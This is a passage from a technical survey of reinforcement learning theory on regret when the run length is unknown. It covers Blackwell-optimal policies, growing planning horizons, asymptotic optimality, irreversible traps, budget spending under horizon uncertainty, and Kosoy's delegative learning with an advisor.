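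That distance is tiny. For the corridor with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula allows an effective horizon of up to about 10^94,469, whereas the true threshold is 5,050. Linear programming can still find the policy in polynomial time, because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ rather than on the length of the horizon. But a learner that estimates rewards from samples can't use the bound, because it doesn't know m. However many samples it has, rewards slightly closer together would fit them almost as well and would raise the threshold.

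### Learning a Blackwell-optimal policy

Boone and Tuynman (2025) prove in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that an agent in a communicating environment can converge on the right policy without knowing when it has done so.

The difficult case is an exact tie. If rooms 0 and 100 both give 0.50 on average, an agent in room 0 should stay, because it would lose 50 units of reward during the walk and gain nothing afterward. But if the rewards are noisy, the agent's estimate for room 100 will be higher about half the time, however much data it has. If it solves its estimated environment exactly, about half of the policies it computes will therefore include the walk.

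Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, instead treats actions as tied at step t if their long-run rewards differ by less than t^(−1/4), and chooses among those tied for best by their shorter-term reward. Estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, roughly as t^(−1/2), so the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. But the tolerance makes HOPE slow to act on real differences. For example, it treats long-run rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 as tied until step 100 million.

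Boone and Tuynman also ask when an algorithm can stop and announce, with a chosen confidence, that its policy is optimal. It can do so exactly when the environment has only one Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a policy that no single change of action would improve, judged by the policy's own long-run average and bias. In the tied corridor, staying in room 0 and walking to room 100 are both Bellman-optimal. Raising the reward in room 100 to 0.5001 makes walking the only best policy, and lowering it to 0.4999 makes staying the only best policy for an agent that starts in room 0. No finite amount of data rules out both changes, so the agent can never stop.

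If there is only one such policy, it remains the only one under small enough changes to the environment. The agent can compute how large a change is safe and stop once the error in its estimates is smaller than that. The computed limit is very conservative. With rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the agent would have to try every action more than 10¹⁶ times.

The same condition applies to certifying a policy that has the best long-run average, so this weaker requirement doesn't make more environments certifiable. Boone and Tuynman suggest that requiring only a nearly optimal policy might.

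### Doing well without identifying the policy

Achieving low regret is easier than identifying the best policy with certainty, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal policies loses little reward. In a communicating environment, the guarantees for unknown run lengths imply that one policy can do well under every sufficiently long discount.

Discounting is equivalent, as before, to a run that stops at random after N = 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Suppose one fixed policy has regret of at most c√T for every T. Averaged over the random length, its regret is at most c√N, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. The optimal discounted policy might collect more than g* per step, but only by an amount that totals at most the bias span. Hence

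normalised regret ≤ (c√N + span)/N

This goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and the agent does not need to know γ. UCRL2 has a bound of this kind, up to logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100, c is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The normalised regret is then at most about 0.2 for an effective horizon of 100 million and 0.02 for one of 10 billion.

### A planning horizon that grows with experience

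UCRL2 keeps statistics for every state of the environment, which is impossible in an environment as large as the World Wide Web. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent that sorts its history into a limited number of situations and keeps one estimated value for each action in each situation. It plans with a discount factor that it raises as it gathers experience.

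With a fixed effective horizon τ, their regret bound has two main parts. Estimation errors contribute about τ^(3/2)·√(SAT), where S is now the number of situations the agent distinguishes. Short-sightedness contributes about T·τ_π/τ, where τ_π is the averaging time of the comparison policy π. The averaging time is the smallest number such that π's average reward over any T steps, from any history, is within τ_π/T of its long-run average. Increasing τ raises the first part and lowers the second. The two parts grow at the same rate in T when τ is proportional to T^(1/5).

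The agent doesn't know T, so it uses the current step instead:

1. At steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, set the effective horizon to the fifth root of the step number.
2. Raise all value estimates by the amount the horizon has grown, so that they remain optimistic, and reset the counts of how often each action has been tried.
3. Until the next such step, take the action with the highest estimate and update its value from the reward and the situation that follows, with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

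Resetting the counts makes the agent forget what it learned before, as in the doubling trick. Dong and colleagues do this to simplify the proof. They show that for every policy π and every T, the regret against π's long-run average is at most

(120·√(SA·ln(2T²)) + 5τ_π)·T^(4/5) + 3ΔT + smaller terms

Here Δ, the distortion, is the largest difference in optimal discounted value between two histories that the agent treats as the same situation, over all effective horizons of at least τ_π. Regret is sublinear if Δ is zero. Otherwise, the agent may keep losing up to 3Δ per step compared with π.

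The agent needs its list of situations and the rule for sorting histories into them, but it doesn't need to know T, the right discount, the averaging time, the distortion or the number of states in the environment.

The horizon grows very slowly, as the fifth root of the number of steps taken. In the original corridor, where room 100 gives a reward of 1, the agent needs a horizon of 145 steps and reaches it after about 64 billion steps. If the reward is 0.51, reaching a long enough horizon takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. For 10 situations, 4 actions, an averaging time of 100 and no distortion, the regret bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps. If the agent knew T in advance, a similar algorithm could have regret of order T^(2/3) instead of T^(4/5). Dong and colleagues suspect that a better-designed algorithm could also improve the anytime rate.

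In the simulations, the agent runs a service station and chooses between slow service, which is free, and fast service, which costs 0.50 per step. Each customer pays 1, and fewer arrive if any of the last dozen had to wait long. The agent's situations differ only in whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents never give up slow service, one because it treats demand as fixed and the other because a small amount of fast service doesn't visibly raise demand. Averaged over 200 runs, the agent with a growing horizon learned to use fast service. It learned this far sooner when it raised the horizon smoothly and kept its data than when it followed the theorem's schedule.

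The bound gives a guarantee only when the averaging time is finite, so it is less general than it seems. The averaging time covers every history, including those in which the agent has already made a terrible mistake. If the agent can fall into a trap, a policy that does well outside the trap can't return to its long-run average from inside it, so its averaging time is infinite.

### Discounts that lengthen with age

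An agent that keeps changing its discount can keep changing its plans. Suppose Hutter's button-pressing agent always looks two steps ahead and weights both steps equally. Pressing the button on the next step always gives slightly more reward than pressing it now, so the agent waits at every step and never presses it.

Hutter avoids this by attaching a fixed weight to each point in time instead of to each length of delay. With a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) on step k, the relative weight of steps 100 and 101 is the same whenever the agent compares them, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. This agent presses the button at step 2. Its effective horizon still grows in proportion to its age, and nobody has to choose a time scale in advance.

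Hutter then asks whether the discounted value of future rewards, computed at ever later steps, approaches the long-run average reward. If both converge, their limits are equal for every discount with non-increasing weights and a finite sum. But one may converge without the other. Suppose the agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on. The average tends to 1/2. With a constant discount factor, the discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs of equal rewards eventually grow longer than the effective horizon. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k, the discounted value also tends to 1/2.

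### Asymptotic optimality

With the discount fixed in this way, theorists can ask whether an agent eventually acts optimally in environments far more varied than MDPs. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. At each step, they compare the agent's future discounted value with the best value achievable from the agent's history so far. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero in every environment, which allows infinitely many bad decisions as long as they become rare.

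No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and γ = 0.99. The next 29 steps always carry a quarter of the discount weight, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical until the agent stops, but from then on, 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never discovers this reward, so its value stays at least about 0.25 below the best.

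The weak version is possible for an ordinary discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually follows the best plan for the first environment on a list that fits everything it has seen. At step k, with probability 1/k, it begins a burst of about log k random actions. The random actions take up around a hundred of the first million steps, but the bursts eventually become longer than any fixed effective horizon. The agent is not computable, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy can achieve the weak version.

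Under the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), which don't require designers to choose a time scale, no policy, even an incomputable one, is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The agent would have to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it has already existed. Hutter notes that learning is still possible with this discount in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to where it was.

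Randomisation helps with the strong version. Leike and colleagues analyse Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random, weighted by its probability given the history, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then picks again. If the true environment belongs to a countable class fixed in advance, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero, even if that environment is random and partly hidden. The result does not guarantee how quickly the gap shrinks, and Leike and colleagues think such a guarantee is unlikely to exist for classes this large.

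### When asymptotic optimality gives low regret

These results concern discounted value from the agent's current position, not regret over a whole run. Leike and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, regret is sublinear in T if the expected gap in value goes to zero.

- **Recoverability.** Let V*(h) be the best discounted value achievable after history h. Compare its average after t steps of the optimal policy with its average after t steps of any other policy. The largest difference, over all other policies, must go to zero as t grows.
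- **A suitable discount.** The weights must be positive and never increase, and for every ε, the number of steps that hold all but a share ε of the remaining weight must grow more slowly than t.

The agent doesn't need to know T, but it does need the discount.

The original corridor is communicating but not recoverable with γ = 0.999. An agent in room 0 has a best value of 0.90, compared with 1 in room 100, and this difference is the same at every t. The difference vanishes only if the effective horizon grows, but the second condition rules out growth in proportion to t. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t satisfy both conditions, since they give an effective horizon of about 2√t. The 100-step walk then lowers the best value by about 5 per cent after a million steps, and by 0.5 per cent after a hundred million.

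Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out. Suppose an agent can receive 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing. At γ = 0.9, the first option has a normalized value of 0.5 and the second 0.65, so the optimal policy takes the second. Over a million steps, it earns almost 500,000 less than the first option would.

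### Regret from where the agent has ended up

Another way to get a bound without recoverability is to change what regret measures. The γ-regret, which Liu and Su introduced in 2021, is the sum over T steps of

(1 − γ)·V*(s_t) − r_t

where s_t is the state the agent is in at step t, r_t is its reward, and V*(s_t) is the best discounted total from that state, without the factor (1 − γ). Zamir and colleagues report that the best possible bound is of order √(SAT/(1 − γ)), up to logarithms, with no assumption about which states can be reached from which. For 10 states, 4 actions and an effective horizon of 1,000, it becomes informative after about 40,000 steps.

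The bound needs no such assumption because the standard of comparison falls with the agent. On average, each term equals

[V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] + γ·[V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)]

where Q*(s_t, a_t) is the best discounted total after taking the action a_t. The first bracket is the cost of choosing a bad action. The second is negative if the agent lands in a worse state, and it cancels most of that cost. The purest case is the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Suppose these rewards are 1 and 0, and the first step gives nothing. An agent that chooses Hell has a γ-regret of γ, which is less than 1, however long the run. Its ordinary regret is T − 1.

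In a communicating environment, γ-regret is still a useful measure. If the effective horizon is much longer than the bias span, the best normalised value is close to g* in every state, so a mistake hardly lowers the standard the agent is measured against. Zamir and colleagues use this to derive their bounds on ordinary regret from bounds on γ-regret.

When mistakes are irreversible, an agent can have low γ-regret and still lose almost all the reward it could have collected. Suppose the tenth floor of a building gives a reward of 0.50 per step, the ninth gives 0.45, and so on down to zero on the ground floor. Each floor above the ground has an untried lever that gives no reward and permanently drops the agent one floor. An optimistic agent pulls all ten levers, because each might lead to a reward of 1 forever. Its total γ-regret is 0.50 + 0.45 + … + 0.05 = 2.75. An agent that stays on the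 tenth floor has zero γ-regret, and over a million steps it collects about 500,000 more reward than the optimistic agent.

Plaut and colleagues object to γ-regret for this reason, noting that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They make the same objection to asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter had already acknowledged that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

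## When do irreversible mistakes rule out an anytime guarantee?

The bounds on ordinary regret in the earlier sections all assume the agent can recover from its mistakes, either because it can return to earlier states or because the task resets. If mistakes can be permanent, some problems are unlearnable for any algorithm. Others are learnable if the agent knows the horizon, but not if a single policy must work for every horizon.

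### What counts as a trap

Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow linearly. The formal definition uses the best normalised value achievable from each state in the limit as γ approaches 1. An action is safe if it keeps this limit as high as the state allows, and any other action lowers it. If a fixed policy enters a trap with probability p and loses c in reward per step from then on, its expected regret over T steps is at least about pcT.

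An inescapable state is not a trap if every policy ends up there. The agent loses nothing by entering it, because the optimal policy ends up there too.

Conversely, a state that the agent can escape may be as damaging as a trap at a given horizon. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step outside a pit and nothing inside it, and takes 10,000 steps to climb out. An agent that falls in loses more than 99.99 per cent of the remaining value at an effective horizon of 1,000, but only 1 per cent at an effective horizon of a million. The pit is not a trap by Kosoy's definition, because any finite delay becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

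### Two buttons

In Kosoy's example, an agent has two actions, a and b. It receives a reward of 1 per step until it first takes b, and nothing from then on. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. The agent cannot observe any difference between the two environments before its first action.

If the agent's first action is *a* with probability q, it ruins itself with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the environments the agent's regret over T steps is at least about T/2. The argument still works if the agent knows T, so even a metapolicy fails. The "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues has the same structure.

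*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in general, no agent can guarantee optimality if the same action is an irreversible mistake in some environments and necessary for high reward in others, and the agent can't tell from its observations beforehand which kind it is in. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) applies this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment. Some computable environments conflict in this way, so AIXI has no regret bound over the whole class.

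AIXI starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate environment. An agent can use a prior to choose the best gamble, but that gamble may still fail half the time. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, when there may be traps, even approximating the best policy for a prior is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently. This holds even for a few candidate environments with few states and no randomness.

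Kosoy describes two common ways of avoiding the difficulty. Many papers assume that there are no traps. Others divide the run into episodes. If the environment doesn't reset between episodes, regret in each one may be measured against what the agent can still attain from its current state, much as in γ-regret. Kosoy points out that some algorithms with a random exploration phase have sublinear regret by this measure, even though such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

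### Adding hints

The choice between two buttons becomes learnable if the agent can gather evidence before it presses one. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the first press is final. Each step the agent waits gives no reward but provides a hint that names one of the buttons. Each hint is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

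Consider an agent that collects n hints, with n odd, and presses the button that most of them name. Let e be the probability that the majority is wrong. An agent that knew the right button would press it at once and have a normalised value of 1, so the normalised regret is

1 − γⁿ(1 − e) ≈ n/N + e

where N is the effective horizon. More hints lower e but delay the reward. With 15 hints, e is 0.42 per cent. With 43, it is about 1 in 191,000.

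| Effective horizon | Best number of hints | Regret with the best number | Regret with 15 hints | Regret with 43 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.0191 | 0.0191 | 0.0421 |
| 1 million | 43 | 0.000048 | 0.0043 | 0.000048 |
| 1 billion | 73 | 0.00000008 | 0.0042 | 0.0000053 |

An agent that knows the horizon can learn this environment. After n hints, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.8ⁿ, so about 4.5·ln N hints reduce this probability to 1/N. Normalised regret is then at most about (4.5·ln N + 1)/N, which goes to zero as N grows. This choice of n gives a metapolicy that succeeds whichever button is right.

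But no column for a fixed number of hints goes to zero. The agent that waits for 15 hints has a 0.42 per cent chance of losing everything, and a longer horizon doesn't reduce that chance. Over a million steps, its expected loss is about 4,255, compared with 48 for the agent that waits for 43 hints.

The agent can use the hints more efficiently by stopping once one button is far enough ahead. If it requires a lead of five hints, it collects about eight on average and presses the wrong button with probability 1 in 1,025. At an effective horizon of 1,000, this halves its normalised regret to about 0.009. At longer horizons, its regret still never falls below about 0.001, the probability that it presses the wrong button.

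### Why no single policy can do it

No stopping rule can avoid this, and neither can any other fixed policy. More generally, consider two environments and an action a that meet three conditions:

- In the first environment, taking a at any time permanently lowers the best attainable long-run reward by at least c per step.
- In the second, an agent that never takes a falls short of the best long-run reward by at least c per step.
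- Any finite history that can occur before a in the second environment can also occur, with positive probability, in the first.

Then no single policy's normalised regret goes to zero in both environments. To see why, suppose a policy succeeds in the second environment.

1. The policy must sometimes take a there. If it never did, its normalised regret would stay at c or above as γ approached 1.
2. There are only countably many finite histories. At least one of them must therefore have a positive probability of occurring and being followed by a. Let n be the number of steps in that history.
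3. The same history can occur in the first environment. The policy has nothing else to go on, so it behaves in the same way, and takes a there with some probability p above zero.
4. Its normalised regret in the first environment is therefore at least about p·c·γⁿ. Neither p nor n depends on γ, because the policy doesn't, so this tends to pc instead of zero.

In the hint example, action a is pressing the left button, which is fatal if the right button pays and necessary if the left one does. Even 15 false hints in a row are possible, with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. An agent that never presses a button can't make a fatal mistake, but it also never earns anything.

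Step 4 of the argument does not apply to a metapolicy, because its policy changes with γ. As the horizon grows, p can shrink without ever having to be zero, from 0.42 per cent at a horizon of 1,000 to 0.0005 per cent at a million.

The third condition matters because a trap doesn't rule out an anytime guarantee by itself. Suppose each step of waiting also had a 10 per cent chance of producing an infallible sign. A fixed policy could wait for the sign, however long it took, and then press the right button. It would wait about ten steps on average and never make a fatal mistake, so its normalised regret would be about 10/N. The guarantee fails when the agent must eventually take the risky action but can never be certain that it is safe.

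*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines learning in terms of metapolicies, which makes it easier to extend results from small classes of environments to large ones. If each finite subset of a countable class has a metapolicy that learns it, then the whole class has one too. At each horizon, the agent uses a policy suited to the first few environments in a list of the class, and it covers more of the list as the horizon grows. Every environment is eventually included, so regret goes to zero in each. A single policy can't be adjusted to the horizon, and the hint example shows that it can fail to learn a class of only two environments.

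### Why the doubling trick fails

The doubling trick turns a metapolicy for bandits into an anytime algorithm, but it can fail when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the agent first assumes an effective horizon of 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on. In the first phase it waits for 15 hints and presses a button, which leaves nothing to decide in later phases. If the press was wrong, the agent earns no reward in any later phase, however well its policy suits the assumed horizon.

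In a bandit, the regret from a bad phase could not exceed the length of that phase. Here, the first phase has a 0.42 per cent chance of causing a loss on every step of every later phase. The total regret is therefore the same as that of the 15-hint policy, about 0.0042 per step.

Starting with a longer assumed horizon lowers the lifetime risk of a wrong press but raises regret if the effective horizon is short. If the first phase assumes a million steps, the agent waits for 43 hints and the risk falls to about 0.0005 per cent. But at an effective horizon of 1,000, its normalised regret is 0.042, more than twice what it needs to be. A designer can make the lifetime risk as small as they like, but has to choose it before knowing the horizon.

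Waiting for more hints in each new phase doesn't work either. An agent that never presses earns nothing at any horizon, and one that is certain to press eventually does so after a finite number of hints, which may be wrong.

### An agent that never stops exploring

One policy can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, even when mistakes are irreversible, but a ruined agent can count as optimal by this standard, as noted above. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent.

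Cohen and colleagues call an event "accessible" if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. For example, falling is accessible to a robot that passes the same cliff every day and would have a 1 per cent chance of falling if it tried to climb down.

The agent can't give up on that plan for good. As in Lattimore and Hutter's example with "up" and "down", some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen, but in it the next attempt leads to reward forever, so the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk, the robot's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and this chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

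The only alternative is that the dangerous situations stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "incapacitated" because they think an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every opportunity to destroy itself without also losing much of its other ability. This argument seems less compelling for an agent with a narrow task, and they acknowledge that it would not apply to a chess program.

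The theorem assumes that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum, because an agent that already receives nearly maximal reward has no reason to explore. Cohen and colleagues note that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

In the hint example, a fixed policy takes one irreversible risk, which can have a tiny chance of ruin. Here the guarantee has to hold in every computable environment and from every position, so the agent keeps taking such risks until one destroys it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual assumption of recoverable mistakes may therefore have misled research on exploration. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often performs only slightly worse with another, but one designed for recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible.

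### Spending a limited stock

In an MDP with finitely many states, an agent that knows its environment can follow a Blackwell-optimal policy at every long enough horizon, so the separation above needs two environments. But if each decision uses up something the agent can't replace, an unknown horizon can cause large losses even in a single environment that the agent knows completely.

Suppose an agent has a stock of 100 units and receives a reward of √x whenever it spends x units in one step. Because the square root gives diminishing returns, the agent earns the most by spending the stock evenly over the run. In a run of 100 steps, it should spend 1 unit per step, for a total reward of 100. In a run of 10,000 steps, it should spend 0.01 units per step, for a total of 1,000.

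An agent that plans for 100 steps has nothing left after that, so it collects only a tenth of the best possible total if the run lasts 10,000 steps. An agent that plans for 10,000 steps also collects only a tenth of the best possible total if the run stops at 100. Planning for 1,000 steps yields 32 per cent of the best possible total in both cases.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, study a general form of this problem, with several resources and random requests. For example, an airline buying advertisements has a fixed budget but can't predict how many people will search for flights after a change in travel rules. Balseiro and colleagues measure an algorithm by the share it collects of the best total reward in hindsight. This share tends to 1 for large problems when T is known, but no algorithm can guarantee any positive share if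 T can be anything.

The square-root example shows why. Let B be the stock, so the best total for a run of T steps is √(BT). Suppose the run may stop at any step from τ₁ to τ₂, and the agent wants at least a share c of the best total for a run of that length, whenever it stops.

1. To have c·√(Bτ₁) after τ₁ steps, the agent must spend at least c²B by then.
2. At each later step t, the best total grows by about √B/(2√t). To keep up, the agent needs a reward of c times this amount, which costs c²B/(4t) units.
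3. These costs add up to about (c²B/4)·ln(τ₂/τ₁). Balseiro and colleagues prove that no other way of meeting the target uses less of the stock.
4. The agent has only B units in total, so c can be at most about 1/√(1 + ¼·ln(τ₂/τ₁)).

For a run of between 100 and 10,000 steps, the limit is 68 per cent. If the longest possible run is a trillion times the shortest, it is 36 per cent. The limit goes to zero as τ₂ grows, because the sum of 1/t is unbounded. Each tenfold increase in the possible length requires another equal share of the finite stock.

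With other reward functions, the limit can fall faster. Balseiro and colleagues prove that for large τ₂/τ₁, no algorithm can guarantee more than

e · ln ln(τ₂/τ₁) / ln(τ₂/τ₁)

This bound holds with a single resource and identical requests that the agent knows in advance. Some probability distributions over T are just as hard even for an agent that knows the distribution, because the agent is compared with one that knows T itself.

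The doubling trick fails here too. An algorithm tuned for a first phase of 100 steps tries to use up the stock by step 100, because leftover stock doesn't count toward its objective. The next phase then starts with none. Even if the stock were divided among the phases in advance, the usual proof would not apply, because joining the best plans for each phase doesn't give the best plan for the whole run.

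### A declining spending schedule

Balseiro and colleagues' remedy is to spend quickly at first and then gradually slow down. In its simplest form, the agent aims to spend

- B/(τ₁·(1 + ln(τ₂/τ₁))) on each of the first τ₁ steps,
- B/(t·(1 + ln(τ₂/τ₁))) on each later step t.

This uses at most the whole stock by step τ₂. Whenever the run stops, the agent has spent on each step at least 1/(1 + ln(τ₂/τ₁)) of what it could have spent by dividing the stock evenly over the run. For large problems, it therefore collects at least about that fraction of the best total reward, for every reward function and request distribution the model allows.

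In the example with 100 units and 100 to 10,000 steps, the agent spends 0.178 units on each of the first 100 steps and 17.8/t units on each later step t. The general guarantee is 18 per cent of the best total. With square-root rewards, the agent collects 42 per cent if the run stops at 100 steps and 80 per cent if it lasts for 10,000. An algorithm that plans for a single run length can't guarantee more than 10 per cent for this range across all reward functions, even with the best choice of length.

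When requests vary, the agent can't simply use a fixed amount of each resource at every step. Balseiro and colleagues' algorithm assigns each resource an internal price and chooses the action with the highest reward minus the cost of the resources it uses. The algorithm raises a resource's price when it uses more than the schedule allows and lowers the price when it uses less. The agent needs to know τ₁ and τ₂ but not the distribution of requests.

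Optimising the schedule for a particular range of run lengths can also improve it. For runs of between 10 and 100 steps, Balseiro and colleagues found a schedule that guarantees 54 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the simple formula.

### Hiring and selling

A similar result holds for stock that can't be divided. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews n candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. If the employer knows n, a good strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent and then hire the first candidate who is better than everyone so far. For large n, this finds the best candidate about 37 per cent of the time. Xu (2026) notes in *Degree-Parameterized Analysis of Sampling-Based Online Matching* that without knowing n, no policy has any positive guarantee.

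No policy can have at least a 10 per cent chance of hiring the best candidate for every n. Suppose one did. The best of the first 10,000 candidates is among the first 100 with a probability of only 1 per cent. To succeed at n = 10,000, the policy must therefore hire someone between candidates 101 and 10,000 with a probability of at least 9 per cent. The same applies between 10,001 and a million, and to every later range that ends at 100 times the previous limit. Twelve such ranges would require a total of at least 108 per cent, but the probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent because the employer can hire only once.

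The loss is smaller if a longer run can't greatly increase what the stock is worth. Wang, Nourmohammadi Sigaroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop Matters*, study a seller with a fixed amount of a divisible good, such as stored energy, whose price changes at each step within known limits. If the highest possible price is ten times the lowest, a seller who sells everything at once gets at least a tenth of the best possible revenue, whatever the run length. The best guarantees are considerably higher:

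| What the seller knows | Guaranteed share of the best possible revenue |
|---|---|
| The run will last 10 steps | 50% |
| The run will last 100 steps | 48% |
| Nothing until the last step, then that it is the last | 48% |
| Nothing at any time | 30% |

These figures assume that the seller can sell any amount in one step. A seller warned on the last step can therefore sell the remaining stock at the lowest price or better, while one who gets no warning may be left with worthless stock. As the run gets longer, the guarantee for a known length falls towards the guarantee with a last-step warning, so knowing the length from the start adds little in a long run.

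## How does delegating to an advisor restore a regret bound?

No algorithm can learn by trial and error which of two buttons is fatal. But if the agent can ask an advisor who knows which one is safe to press first, it can press the same button from then on. In Kosoy's two-button example, this gives zero regret in both environments.

Delegative reinforcement learning extends this idea to any finite list of possible environments with finitely many states. At each step, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act in its place. The advisor's action has the same effect as the agent's would, and the agent sees which action it was. Kosoy traces the setting to a 1997 report that called it "ask for help", and knows of no earlier regret bound for it. Kosoy's bound compares the agent with the best policy followed from the first step, so regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap.

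### What the advisor has to do

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward.
- It takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The first condition is strict, but the second is easy to meet. No mistake is permanent in the corridor with 101 rooms, so an advisor that stays, walks left or walks right with equal probability is sane for any ε below 1/3. Acting alone, this advisor would collect less than 1 per cent of the available reward.

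The agent doesn't know exactly how the advisor behaves. It starts with a list of M hypotheses, each specifying a transition rule and an advisor policy that is sane under that rule. One of them must be true. The agent already knows how much reward each state gives.

### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling. It divides the run into intervals of ℓ steps (the paper calls this length T) and uses a small probability η as a threshold for discarding hypotheses.

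1. Give each hypothesis a probability of 1/M.
2. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
3. At each step, find the long-run optimal action under the drawn hypothesis. Take it if, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor might choose that action in the current state. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
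5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is below η, and rescale the rest.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3 until the interval ends, or delegates if no action passes.

The agent runs this test without consulting the advisor, by checking what the advisor might do under each hypothesis. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor never enters a trap, so until the agent discards that hypothesis, any action that leads to a trap fails the test and the agent doesn't take it.

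Discarding hypotheses is risky, but without it the agent might keep asking about actions that the advisor will never take. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, a certain action is best and the advisor takes it 10 per cent of the time. Under the second, the action is a trap and the advisor never takes it. If the second is true, each delegation multiplies the odds of the first by 0.9 but never refutes it. With η = 0.01, the agent discards the first hypothesis after 44 delegations. If the first is true, there is a 1 per cent chance that the advisor won't take the action in 44 delegations, in which case the agent discards the true hypothesis.

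### A panel with three buttons

An example from the discussion of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the algorithm with a panel of three buttons, A, B and C. One button gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed, one does nothing, and one permanently breaks the panel. The buttons can be matched to these roles in six ways, so there are six hypotheses. Suppose the advisor presses the reward button half the time and the one that does nothing the other half.

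Suppose the agent draws a hypothesis under which pressing A gives a reward. A is fatal under two of the other hypotheses, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor presses A and receives a reward, A is safe under both remaining hypotheses, and the agent presses it from then on.

If the advisor presses B and nothing happens, then either A gives reward and C is fatal, or the reverse. If the drawn hypothesis is one of these two, the agent keeps delegating until the advisor presses the button that gives reward. Otherwise, the agent has no plan for the rest of the interval, so it presses B, the only button it knows to be safe, until the interval ends, and then draws again.

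The agent delegates twice on average and loses 1 + (ℓ − 1)/3 units of reward, where ℓ is the number of steps in an interval. With 13-step intervals it loses 5 units, so its normalised regret is about 0.000005 at an effective horizon of a million steps.

Always delegating would also avoid breaking the panel, but the advisor earns only 0.5 per step, so an agent can have low regret only if it eventually does better than its advisor. Kosoy makes the same point with a bandit, where even random choice counts as sane because every action is safe.

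### The regret bound

Kosoy proves that the normalised regret, averaged over the M hypotheses, is at most a constant times the sum of four terms:

ηM + b/ℓ + √((1 − γ)·ℓ·ln M/η) + (1 − γ)·ℓ·(ln M/η²)·(1/ε + A)

Here A is the number of actions, and b measures how much reward the agent loses to recoverable mistakes, averaged over the hypotheses. Kosoy defines b by how fast a state's normalised value can change as the discount factor varies between γ and 1. It is closely related to the bias span, and both are 100 in the original corridor.

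The ηM term bounds the regret from discarding the true hypothesis. The agent discards hypotheses on at most M − 1 occasions before only one is left, and each time it discards the true one with probability at most η, so the probability that it ever does so is at most ηM. If it does, it may then enter a trap and lose everything.

**Switching plans** contributes the b/ℓ term of the regret bound. At the end of an interval, the agent may be in a worse position than an optimal policy would have reached. Because it has taken only safe actions, it loses at most about b units of reward per interval this way. An effective horizon contains 1/((1 − γ)ℓ) intervals, and multiplying the total loss by (1 − γ) gives b/ℓ.

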